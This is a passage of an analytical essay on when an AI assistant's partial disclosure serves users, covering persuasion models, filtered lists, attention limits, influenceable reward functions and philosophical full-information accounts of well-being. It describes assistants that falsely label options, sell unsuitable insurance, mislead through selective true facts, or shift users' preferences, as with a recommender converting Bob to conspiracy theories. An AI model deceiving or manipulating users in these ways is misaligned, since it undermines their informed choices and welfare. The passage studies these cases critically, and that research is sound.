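| Moderately noisy (β = 1) | 2.00 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| Slightly noisy (β = 2) | 2.00 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| Rational | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The least reliable user does best with the full manual, because it shows them when 7 is at stake, and they choose more reliably when they know that. Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this result: when β is small enough, extra information never lowers a noisy user's payoff. Fairly reliable users are the ones who can gain from not knowing how much better the best option is. In the insurance example, full disclosure is best at every level of noise, because certainty makes the gap between buying and declining as wide as it can be, and a Boltzmann-rational user makes the fewest mistakes when the gap is widest.

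### Filtered lists and filtering policies

An assistant may also hide things because it has no other way to pass on what it knows. Emmons and colleagues imagine a user who asks a computer which versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming graphics chips, are available to install. Some of the ten versions are available, and some of those are compatible with the user's other software. Only the assistant can see which are compatible, and all it can do is remove versions from the list the user sees. The user installs one of the remaining versions and gets 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

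The assistant's best policy is to remove every incompatible version. If two of five versions are compatible, a user who picks at random succeeds 40% of the time with the full list and always with the filtered one. This works even if the user doesn't know about the filter. Yet every removal is an interfering action, since the assistant could have left the version on the list. Emmons and colleagues conclude that in some games every optimal pair of policies includes interfering actions.

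They then apply the definition to whole policies, assuming the human knows the assistant's policy. The shorter list is less informative than the full one to a user who knows only that the assistant removed some versions. But if the user knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the shorter list shows which versions are compatible, which the full list would not. The filter therefore interferes at the level of actions but not at the level of the policy.

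Emmons and colleagues prove that interference at the policy level is never necessary when the assistant and user both play optimally. Suppose an optimal assistant's policy gives the user less information than another policy with the same effects on the world. If the assistant switches to the more informative policy, the user can add the missing noise themselves and act exactly as before, so the reward doesn't fall. To show that these switches eventually end, Emmons and colleagues select the optimal policy that leaves the user least uncertain about the state.

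The theorem doesn't apply to noisy users, because its proof requires that users be able to act as though they had seen less. A Boltzmann-rational user who reads in the manual that only 1 is at stake can't choose as carefully as they would have with the summary, because their error rate depends on what they now believe.

Users who take every choice at face value are not protected either. In another example, a user picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant later picks one on the user's behalf. The user cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand of ordinary processor. Both machines on offer have ordinary processors, but the assistant can falsely label one as a graphics machine to see whether the user picks it. The user's choice is worth up to 1, and the assistant's later choice is worth up to 10. If the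 assistant starts with no idea of the user's preferences, honest labels bring 6 on average (1 now and 5 later) and the false label brings 10.5. The best policy for the user therefore includes deceiving them about what is on offer, unless the assistant can ask about their preferences, in which case the user gets 11. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant has no need to interfere when communication is free in both directions and both sides play optimally.

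Free communication from the assistant to the user also solves the problem in the package list example. An assistant that writes text could print all the available versions and mark the compatible ones, which would be full disclosure in the sense used here and would give the user the same payoff of 1 as the filter does. The example therefore shows that a filtered list can beat a raw one, but not that partial disclosure can beat full disclosure. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take up users' time and users sometimes misunderstand them.

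### Users with limited attention

A user may also skip part of what the assistant provides, and they may skip the wrong part. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, study a well-meaning adviser whose listener must make an effort to process information and decides how much to take in. They show that providing everything is always optimal if and only if there is a single issue to learn about. With several issues, holding back information on one can lead the listener to pay attention to another. The insurance example has a single issue, whether the insurance suits the user, so limited attention gives the assistant no reason to withhold anything.

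In *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), the same three economists study a case with more than one issue. A teacher prepares a student for an exam where each question's right answer is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may give any number a between −1 and 1, and scores 4 − (a − θ)², where θ is the right answer. The effort of learning lowers the student's payoff by κ times the squared distance between their beliefs before and after. The teacher wants the highest possible score and ignores this loss.

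The student attends to the difference between two messages if the squared change in their answer is at least κ times the squared distance between the two beliefs. Suppose the three answers (true, false and uncertain) are equally likely and κ is 0.6. Being certain of one answer is a squared distance of 2 from being certain of another, so the squared change in the student's answer has to be at least 1.2. The squared change is 4 between true and false, but only 1 between true and uncertain. So if the teacher provides everything, the student learns whether each question leans true or false, answers 2/3 or −2/3, and never finds out which questions are uncertain.

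The teacher can score higher by labelling about 7% of the true and false questions "uncertain". This makes the "uncertain" label slightly unreliable, so the belief it produces is closer to those produced by the other two labels, and the label becomes just worth the student's attention. The student then answers 1, −1 or 0 and is wrong only on the mislabelled questions.

| What the teacher provides | Average score | Score less attention cost |
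|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Everything | 3.78 | 3.64 |
| Everything, with 7% relabelled | 3.95 | 3.60 |

Withholding information raises the student's score but leaves the student worse off once their effort is counted. This must happen in the model, because a student with access to everything already picks the best trade-off between score and effort. So whether the user-optimal policy differs from full disclosure depends on whether the user's effort counts as part of their welfare. The economists call their approach "paternalistic information design".

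Other models give similar results for disclosure laws. In *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, observers divide their attention between what they hear and what a failure to disclose implies. Rules that require more disclosure can then make beliefs less accurate and reduce welfare, and disclosure on one subject can crowd out disclosure on an unrelated one. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) review the literature on such laws in *Disclosure* and include limited attention among the psychological factors that can radically change economists' predictions.

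### Users who have feelings about the information

Knowing something can be pleasant or painful even when it changes no decision. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, add this to the persuasion model by letting the listener's payoff depend directly on their belief as well as on their action. They distinguish disliking information for its own sake from disliking it on balance, once its usefulness is counted. Someone about to give a talk may not want to hear about typos in their slides if they can't fix them. If they have a computer and can fix them, they would want to know, even though the news is still unwelcome. A listener should hear everything if they like information on balance and nothing if they dislike it.

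The difficult cases involve listeners who dislike information but need it. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that an adviser loses nothing by giving such listeners only a recommended action. For example, a doctor can tell a patient which treatment to take without explaining what the test implies about the illness.

How much to reveal depends on the kind of discomfort. Suppose the insurance user dislikes changing their mind, and loses λ for each unit by which their belief moves. Full disclosure moves the belief by 0.42 on average and improves decisions by 0.3. Full disclosure is therefore best if λ is below about 0.71, and silence is best if λ is higher. No partial disclosure is better than both, which agrees with Lipnowski and Mathevet's advice to tell such a person everything or nothing.

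A person who struggles with temptation needs a different policy. In Lipnowski and Mathevet's example of someone who is tempted to spend instead of investing, the adviser should reveal everything about the investment's return, but perhaps only part of what they know about the weather at a holiday destination. The published version (2018) summarizes the advice by saying that such a person "should not know what he is missing".

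Some patients want to hear good news but would rather not know about an illness that nobody can treat. A doctor who reports only good news doesn't help them, because they will correctly take silence as bad news. Lipnowski and Mathevet find that the doctor should recommend "no treatment" only to healthy patients, but should sometimes recommend drastic measures, such as never smoking again, to healthy patients too. A patient who receives the drastic advice can still hope to be healthy. The policy that sells the most insurance has the same pattern, with errors only in the advice to buy. An auditor who looked only at the advice therefore could not tell whether it was meant to help the patient or to make a sale.

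### Choosing which facts to highlight

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies a more practical way to disclose less. An algorithm sees every feature of a case, such as a job application or a house, and shows the decision-maker at most k of them. It can't alter the features it shows, so everything the decision-maker sees is true. A naive decision-maker takes the highlighted features at face value and makes their best guess about the rest. A sophisticated one also knows the selection rule and considers why the algorithm chose these features.

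Sophisticated and naive users can need very different policies. Suppose a case has a minor feature worth 0 or 1 and a major feature worth 0 or 9, all four combinations are equally likely, and the algorithm may show only one feature. If it shows the minor feature when the sum of the two is odd and the major one when the sum is even, a sophisticated user can work out both values exactly. If they see a minor feature of 1, they know that the sum is odd, so the major feature must be 0. A naive user learns only the value shown, and their average squared error is 10.25. It would be only 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the major feature. Guo and Spiess show that either kind of user can lose an unlimited amount from a policy designed for the other. They also prove that finding the best policy for sophisticated users is computationally intractable in general, even when the algorithm may show just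 one feature, while finding the best policy for naive users is manageable as long as k is fixed. They therefore recommend designing for naive users.

Guo and Spiess test this in a simulation based on survey data from 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area. A simulated naive buyer tries to estimate 44 characteristics of each home, including its market value, which the algorithm knows but may not show. The buyer's error is 1 if they see nothing. Lower is better:

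| Features shown | Error |
|---|---|
| The same 10 for every home | 0.385 |
| 10 chosen for each home | 0.160 |
| All 43 apart from market value | 0.236 |
| As many as help, chosen for each home (typically 25) | 0.132 |

The buyer estimates a home's value more accurately from ten well-chosen features than from all 43, because features only weakly related to the value can still pull the estimate in the wrong direction. But the algorithm picks features by how much they reduce the buyer's actual error, which it can calculate only because it has the market value. Its selection therefore moves the buyer's estimate towards a number it isn't allowed to show. If it could show that number along with the 43 features, the error would be zero. As with the package list, the buyer does better with a selection than with every fact the algorithm may show, but those facts are only part of the information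 it has.

### A perfectly aligned assistant as the benchmark

To use user-optimal disclosure as a baseline, one has to work out what payoff it would give the user. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) calculates this with an imaginary assistant whose goals are exactly the user's. The user and the assistant each have some information and talk for a limited number of rounds. The assistant commits to a rule for conducting the conversation, and the user, who knows the rule, makes the best possible use of it. The benchmark is the highest expected payoff any such rule could give the user. It can't exceed what the user would get from knowing everything both sides know, and it falls short of that if the messages are too limited to convey what the user needs.

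No real assistant is perfectly aligned, so Collina and colleagues ask when competition between misaligned assistants would serve the user as well as a perfectly aligned one. Their condition is that the user's payoff lies near the convex hull of the assistants' payoffs. This means that some weighted average of the assistants' payoffs, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's payoff for every action and every state of the world. In their example, a doctor consults several medical AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company. Each system's payoff is higher for better treatments but also for its sponsor's drugs. If all the companies take part, the biases cancel out and the average of the systems' payoffs equals the doctor's.

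They prove that in every equilibrium among the assistants, the user gets at least the benchmark minus 2ε, provided that a perfectly aligned assistant could lead the user to the best action. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose one assistant switched to the rule that a perfectly aligned assistant would use. The user could ignore the others, so they would get at least the benchmark.
2. The result would be the same whichever assistant switched, because the user would learn the best action and take it.
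3. In equilibrium no assistant gains by switching, so each one's payoff is at least as high as it would be after the switch. The same is true of any weighted average of their payoffs.
4. The right weighted average is within ε of the user's payoff, apart from the constant. The user's equilibrium payoff can therefore fall below the benchmark by at most ε on each side of the comparison, or 2ε in total.

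Opposed interests between assistants are not enough to protect the user. Suppose one insurance assistant earns a fee if the user buys and another earns a fee if the user declines. Neither fee depends on whether the insurance suits the user, so no weighted average of the assistants' payoffs comes closer to the user's payoff than ε = 0.5. The guarantee is then 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If both assistants also had an equal stake in the user's welfare, the two fees would cancel and the guarantee would be 1.0.

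The theorem also assumes that users know how each assistant behaves and can consult all of them. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for users who test every assistant and then rely only on the one that serves them best. This behavior is closer to how people choose products, and the result doesn't assume that a perfectly aligned assistant could lead the user to the best action.

### What "everything" means in open text

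Full disclosure is easy to define in these models because each has a fixed list of facts, whether two flags, ten software versions or 43 features of a house. An assistant that answers in open text has no such list. It could add true sentences indefinitely, and it must also choose their order, wording and emphasis. Even its source material can be too long to pass on. Emmons and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in 2,000,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of 16 novels.

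A complaint that an assistant "didn't tell the user everything" can also use either of two baselines, a user who has access to everything or one who has learned everything. The exam student who has access to everything scores 3.78, while one who had learned everything would score 4. An assistant could follow a policy of giving users access to everything, but it can't guarantee that a person who gets tired or stops reading will learn it all. Having learned everything is still a useful upper limit for users who don't make mistakes.

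We could narrow "everything" to whatever could change the user's decision. In the manual-page example, the short summary would then count as full disclosure, because the size of the difference never affects which flag is better. But this holds only for the choice between the flags. A user deciding whether to spend an hour testing both needs to know whether 1 or 7 is at stake. The narrower definition works where the decision is known in advance, such as whether to buy a particular insurance policy, and a regulator or evaluator can list the facts to check. It works badly for a general assistant whose users may want the same answer for many purposes.

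### Who decides what is best for the user

User-optimal disclosure doesn't require defining "everything", but someone has to decide what counts as a good result for the user. In the exam example, the teacher and the student would choose different policies, because the teacher counts only the score. Collina and colleagues take the user's payoff as given, so their benchmark can't settle such a disagreement.

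The standard can also justify taking the decision away from the user. In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a user chooses between five products, each with two attributes worth between 0 and 1. The user sees one attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the other attribute of two of them. The assistant can hide up to four products. When the user chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four, which makes the choice for the user, even though it knows less than the user does. This raises the average payoff from about 1.0 to 1.21. A careful user choosing from all five products would average 1.33, so hiding four would lower their average payoff by about 0.12.

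An assistant that misjudges its user can therefore do harm while trying to help. In the manual-page example, a moderately noisy user does 0.07 better with the summary than with the manual. If the assistant mistakes a very noisy user for a moderately noisy one, the summary leaves that user 0.33 worse off, a loss about five times as large as the gain. A developer with something to sell could also leave out an insurance policy's exclusions and claim to be sparing users confusion. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that highlighting makes this possible, because a misaligned algorithm can mislead people with true facts by omitting the most relevant ones.

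Defenders of selective disclosure can reply that a user who knows the filtering rule can interpret what the assistant leaves out. Emmons and colleagues prove that such a user can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes with what they see. For example, things the user considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Interference makes this user less certain but doesn't systematically mislead them, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception".

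The reply works against the charge of deception but is weaker against the charge of paternalism. A rational user who faces the sales-maximizing insurance policy also has calibrated beliefs, and still gains nothing from the advice. Knowing the rule also does little for people who don't apply it. Farina and Leccese (2025) report in *Hiding a Flaw?* that people in earlier experiments remained too optimistic about what a sender had left out. Even a user who reasons about omissions needs an accurate picture of the world. In Guo and Spiess's simulation with three highlighted features, accounting for the selection rule reduced the error on fresh simulated homes from 0.27 to 0.23 but increased it on the real homes from 0.25 to 0.26. Guo and Spiess attribute this to the gap between their statistical model and the actual housing market.

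Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could tell users when they are filtering and let them override it. This has almost no downside for the package list, since users can leave the filter on if they trust it or ask for all the versions if they don't. For the exam student, an override would undo the teacher's policy. The student would look at everything, score 3.78 instead of 3.95, and be better off by their own measure. Following the teacher's judgement anyway needs some further justification, such as the student having agreed to be told less.

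## Models in which information changes what the user wants

The users in the models so far make mistakes, get tired and dislike bad news, but each has a single measure of how well things turn out that stays the same whatever the assistant says. Some true information changes what a person wants. The measure then changes too, so W no longer has a single value.

Most information doesn't do this. When the insurance user learns that the insurance suits them, they start wanting to buy it, but only because they have a new belief about how to reach an old goal. Now take a user who enjoys cheap wine and asks an assistant what people see in the expensive kind. The assistant can explain, truthfully, how to notice flavours and faults, or it can stay silent. If it explains, the user learns to love good wine, spends far more on it and stops enjoying the cheap bottles. Suppose the user's tastes rate the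 two outcomes like this:

| Tastes that do the rating | Telling | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier tastes | 2 | 3 |
| The tastes that telling produces | 5 | 1 |

Compared with silence, telling costs the user 1 by their earlier tastes and gains them 4 by their later ones.

This problem affects all four baselines. Silence is worth 3 by the user's earlier tastes and 1 by the later ones, while full disclosure is worth 2 and 5. The user-optimal policy is silence by the earlier tastes and telling by the later ones, and a loyal adviser would have to know which tastes to serve. The proof that full disclosure is best for rational users and silence is worst also fails, because it relied on informed users being able to act as though they knew less. This user could still buy the cheap bottle but would no longer enjoy it. By their earlier tastes, full disclosure leaves them worse off than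 silence, even though they understand everything they hear.

Adding up the columns gives telling 7 and silence 4, but this assumes that a point means the same under both sets of tastes. Dividing the later tastes' scores by ten would describe the same preferences equally well, and the totals would then be 2.5 for telling and 3.1 for silence. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) cites Allan Gibbard's defence of a nineteenth-century view that comparing utilities within one person is as much a problem as comparing them between people.

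### Reward functions that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formally model cases in which information changes what the user wants. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward. They add the user's cognitive state, or outlook, which covers everything that affects how the user rates the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each outlook θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can move the user from one outlook to another. Any of these functions can be used to score any step, even a step at which the user holds a different outlook. The total reward to maximize is therefore undefined until somebody decides which outlook's scores count.

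In their main example, an AI can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural outlook. The payoffs for each step are:

| Bob's outlook | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, natural Bob rates constant inaction at 30 and constant conspiracies at −300, while influenced Bob rates them at −300 and 300, respectively. No policy gets the highest rating from both.

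Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI in this position. One adds up the ratings Bob gives each step as it happens. Showing him conspiracies then scores −100, 100 and 100, a total of 100, while doing nothing scores 30. An AI with this objective converts Bob if it has at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective. Rating everything by Bob's final outlook favors converting him even with one step. Rating everything by his initial outlook protects him if he starts out natural, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one. Of two other objectives, one looks only one step ahead and the other uses an outlook fixed in advance, which somebody has to choose.

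The choice is harder than Bob's case may suggest, because the same payoffs also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Diana doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. The two cases are mathematically identical, so someone who would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana can't justify both choices with a rule based only on the payoffs.

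### Influence measured against inaction

The other three objectives use a baseline. To say that an AI influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues point out, we have to answer the question "relative to what?" Their answer is the inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at any step. It defines how the user's outlook would have evolved naturally. A policy influences the user if it changes the probabilities of the outlooks they go through over the H steps:

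P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction)

For an assistant that answers questions, the obvious candidate for inaction is silence.

The natural-shifts objective rates each step by the outlooks the user would have had at that point under inaction, weighted by their probability:

maximize E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) × R_θ(step t) ]

This objective allows for people who change their minds by themselves, and under it the AI leaves Bob alone. But it fails in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. If the AI does nothing, he never becomes a poet and keeps the ambition, so the objective rates everything by that ambition. The AI therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is worth −10 by his new outlook. The objective gives no weight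 to an outlook that only the AI's actions would produce, even if the person who holds it is miserable.

The constrained real-time objective adds up the ratings the user gives at the time but forbids any influence:

maximize E[ Σ_t R_{θ_t}(step t) ], subject to P(outlooks | policy) = P(outlooks | inaction)

Derek is safe under this rule, but the AI can do very little. Inaction is optimal under the rule in all five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies. A tutor or therapist could hardly work under such a rule, since people often go to them to see things differently.

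The third objective permits influence that no outlook objects to. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every outlook the user could come to hold rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward when every step is scored under outlook θ. Inaction always passes, so Carroll and colleagues add a tie-breaker. Among the policies that pass, they choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better under at least one outlook and at least as good under all the others. The combination, which they call ParetoUD, doesn't require comparing points between outlooks, and it guarantees that no version of the user is worse off than if the system didn't exist. None of the other seven objectives guarantees this.

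The main drawback, as Carroll and colleagues say, is that the test is too cautious. Natural Bob and tired Diana each rate inaction above every other option, so only inaction passes. Influenced Bob rates inaction at −300 over three steps, but it still passes because only objections to departures from inaction count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which aims to extend this approach, concludes that robustness makes alignment trivial unless we also have a way to evaluate changes in preference.

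The test can also be too permissive. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An AI can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three or four. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks two when he aims for three. This passes the test, because Charlie would rate drinking two units above drinking one under every outlook in the example. But he now worries more and still misses his target, and his rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5. The ratings used in the test cover how much he drinks, but not the change to a more anxious outlook. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express a preference about which outlook to have. A series of accurate health warnings from an assistant could affect a user in the same way.

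### A test that protects its own baseline

If silence is the baseline in the wine example, telling scores 2 and silence scores 3 by the user's earlier tastes, so only silence passes the test of unambiguous desirability. If telling is the baseline, silence scores 1 and telling scores 5 by the later tastes, so only telling passes. The scores are the same in both cases, but the test and its guarantee that no version of the user is worse off both favor whichever option we name as the baseline.

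The other two objectives also reverse when the baseline changes. If the baseline is silence, the natural-shifts objective rates both options by the user's earlier tastes and picks silence, while the constrained objective rules out telling because it would change the user's tastes. If the baseline is telling, the natural-shifts objective uses the later tastes and picks telling, while the constrained objective rules out silence.

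If the measure of payoff were fixed, changing the baseline couldn't change which of two policies had the higher average payoff. In the natural-shifts objective, the baseline determines which tastes are used to rate the policies, so changing it can reverse their order. In the test of unambiguous desirability, the baseline determines which option can be rejected for rating lower under the user's other tastes.

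Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant tells the user with probability p, this policy scores 3 − p by the earlier tastes and 1 + 4p by the later tastes. It scores below silence by the earlier tastes for any p above 0, and below telling by the later tastes for any p below 1. A third option passes against both baselines only if it scores at least 3 by the earlier tastes and at least 5 by the later tastes. Teaching the user about wine and also pointing out good bottles at the old price might achieve this. Such an option won't always exist, but looking for one is probably a better use of a developer's time than arguing about the baseline.

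Defenders of silence can reply that inaction naturally means the AI doesn't exist, but this works less well for systems that have to do something. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show a user news or clickbait, which gets a higher rating at first but leaves users disillusioned. They treat news as inaction because they expect a site that ranks posts by votes to show it by default, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. On a platform that already shows clickbait, we could equally call clickbait inaction. Disillusionment would then be the user's natural outlook, and disillusioned users prefer news. An assistant that normally answers questions in full raises a similar doubt, since refusing to explain wine would depart from its usual practice.

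Silence may also be a poor guide to how the user's tastes would have evolved. Suppose there is a chance q that the user would have learned about wine anyway, from a friend or a book. Natural shifts then gives the later tastes a weight of q and the earlier tastes a weight of 1 − q. Knowing about wine scores 2(1 − q) + 5q and not knowing scores 3(1 − q) + q, so the objective favours telling once q is above 20%. That figure depends on points being comparable between the two sets of tastes. Unambiguous desirability doesn't depend on this, and it still rules out telling for any q below 1, because a chance of not finding out is still better by the earlier tastes.

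Estimating q gets harder when many people use the same assistant, because the assistant may also have changed the tastes of the friend and the author of the book. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines a whole population rather than one user, including how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social ties and differences between people.

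Each set of wine tastes favours the situation that produces it, but preferences can also favour the alternative. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will wish they were unmarried if they marry, and wish they were married if they don't. Similarly, a user may want to know exactly how a relative died until the assistant tells them, and then wish they had never asked. Unambiguous desirability still favours keeping the baseline, because leaving it is always worse by one set of wishes. Natural shifts favours leaving it. If silence is the baseline, natural shifts uses the uninformed wishes and recommends telling, and if telling is the baseline, it uses the informed wishes and recommends silence.

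Since the payoffs don't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, some later work considers how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's moral preferences while they give feedback to an AI. If someone's later answers reflect well-formed preferences, the AI should take the change into account. If the person has stopped weighing all the information in front of them, it may be better to rely on the answers they gave while they were still doing so. The same distinction would separate a wine drinker who has learned to taste more from one who has learned to look at the label. But applying it requires knowing why the preferences changed, which an evaluator can't tell from the before and after ratings alone. *Constructive Alignment* likewise treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself.

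### What a fully informed self would want

One long-standing philosophical proposal for deciding which preferences count defines what is good for a person as what they would want for themselves if they knew everything relevant. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives one of the best-known versions. A+ is a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's psychology and circumstances, unlimited imagination and no defects in reasoning about means and ends. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, supposing A+ were about to take A's place.

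Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his imaginary adviser, knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. According to Railton, facts about Lonnie's body and situation make this true, and the adviser only helps us identify those facts.

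In this account, unlike in full disclosure, Lonnie-Plus has the full information and Lonnie may never get it. Silence can therefore be the right choice, as it probably would be for the user who asks how a relative died and would wish they hadn't. The account comes closest to user-optimal disclosure, because its standard is what a fully informed version of the user would want the assistant to say to the actual user. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds a restriction that matters for any assistant. What my informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what they could reliably convey to me, so it can't rest on changes of desire that they couldn't justify to me.

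Railton asks what A+, the fully informed version of A, would want for A, because the two may have different interests. For example, A+ needs no more information, while A may need a lot. But Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside their own desires completely, and that giving someone the information may change the interests we are trying to measure. He compares this change to the way asking people about their preferences affects their answers.

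In the wine example, this difficulty determines what A+ recommends. A+ knows what a trained palate can taste. They will recommend telling if they have acquired a connoisseur's tastes along with this knowledge and can't put them aside, but silence if they can judge with A's present tastes. Railton also holds that the facts that ground a person's good at a given time must exist at that time, so the user's good before the explanation can differ from their good afterwards. He says that interests that evolve over time raise a number of issues, which he leaves aside.

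### Objections to the informed self

Connie Rosati's first objection is that the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to the person they are supposed to benefit. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, illustrates this with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser, who is her informed self, needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them. But if the actual person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want it.

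Anton Tupa replied in a doctoral thesis that an idealized version of a person can meet Rosati's requirement that someone's good connect with what they care about. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers the related objection that the account identifies a person with their current motives and so leaves no room for questions about what kind of person to become. He argues that a person's motives include their personal ideals. On this view, someone who is unmoved by other people's feelings but would like to be kinder has a reason of their own to listen.

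Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self could compare very different lives. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to have, whereas choosing between two flavours of ice cream doesn't change our tastes. A person needs the right sensibilities to appreciate either life fully. Rosati argues that someone who could appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that they would have no personality of their own from which to prefer one.

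Norlin replies that this shows the informed self is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible. He adds that Rosati's arguments apply only to versions that require the person to know everything there is to know, not to an account based on everything the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself refers to ordinary conditions in which someone is calm and aware of the available information. This weaker version is more practical for judging an assistant, because an evaluator can ask calm, well-informed users what they think of an answer but can't interview an omniscient one. In the wine example, though, a user who meets the condition already has the later tastes, so the evaluator would record a 5 for telling.

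### When the order of information matters

Railton has to explain why there would be a definite fact about what A+ wants. One of his answers is that we can often say how a small change in someone's beliefs would change their desires. Lonnie, for example, would stop wanting the milk if he learned what it would do to him. We might then work out what A+ wants by adding one such change after another. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, a condition Railton calls "admittedly, a big 'if'".

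In the persuasion models, the order in which a rational user receives evidence doesn't affect what the user finally believes. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, and the product is the same in any order. But order can affect what a user wants. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how much a user cares about fine wine, and it starts at 0.5. A tasting lesson moves it halfway to 1. A report of blind tastings, in which drinkers couldn't tell expensive wine from cheap, moves it halfway to 0. A user who gets the lesson first goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. A user who gets the report first goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. If people buy fine wine when the number is above 0.5, only the second user buys it, although both have received the same true information. "Full disclosure" could therefore mean either of two policies with different results, and "what the user would want if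 fully informed" has two possible answers.

A similar problem appears when the informed self has to learn what different lives are like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. *Against Utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of his argument, sets it out as a choice between unsatisfactory options:

- The informed self never lives the lives it compares. It then lacks information that only experience can provide.
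- It lives them one after another and remembers them all. Somebody who remembers drinking great wine for decades won't experience a cheap bottle in the way that a person who has known nothing else does, so the verdict on each life depends on which lives came before it.
- It forgets each life before starting the next. Its verdicts at different times can then contradict each other, and we need a further rule to combine them.

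Sobel argues, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limits we remove when we imagine an informed self play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Don Loeb largely agrees with Sobel and adds that learning enough about every possible life would take more than one lifetime.

*Against Utilitarianism* rejects the assumption that the ideal judge must never make a mistake, because no ethical theory could meet that demand. Without that assumption, a judge who sometimes contradicts themselves is acceptable. The post also reports two other replies. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs, with a points system to deal with ties and cycles, and argues that a ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Tupa denies that the judge has to live the lives, because he doubts that knowing what something is like tells us how good it is.

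These replies work best when one option is clearly better. Lonnie should drink water whatever order he learns things in, and a judge who makes small mistakes will still get this right. The replies are less convincing for the two wine buyers, who differ because of the order in which they learned things, not because either made an error.

A commenter on the post suggests accepting that some lives are incomparable. If some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, neither life is better for that person. This resembles unambiguous desirability, since both allow a verdict only when all the selves agree, but the commenter's suggestion doesn't favour a baseline when they disagree. For the two wine buyers, it implies that neither order of information served the user better. An assistant that earns a commission on fine wine could still choose to present the blind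 tastings first, and a complaint about that would therefore have to concern how it chose the order.

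## Arguments from definitions of manipulation in philosophy and law

Someone who objects to how a seller chose what to say first is usually accusing the seller of manipulation. Many definitions of manipulation in philosophy and law contain a comparison, sometimes in a single word such as "otherwise". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, groups most definitions by whether manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people or puts pressure on them. Some definitions concern only how the influence works, while others concern its result, meaning how a person's beliefs, choices or welfare differ from what they would otherwise have been.

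The insurance assistant's sales-maximizing policy is a good test case because it recommends unsuitable insurance as often as possible while still leaving a rational user 50% confident that the recommended insurance is suitable, which is enough for the user to buy.

### Changing what someone decides

According to Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), Robert Goodin's 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics* judges manipulation by whether the influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the target's "putative will", the decision the target would have made without the manipulation.

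If the alternative is silence, every user would have declined the insurance, so the sales policy goes against the putative will of the 60% who buy. But full disclosure also gets 30% of users to buy insurance they would have declined, and nobody would call that manipulation. A changed decision therefore shows only that the influence worked. Noggle cites Robert Dahl's classic definition of power, getting someone to do something they would not otherwise do, and notes that it covers rational persuasion as well as manipulation and force.

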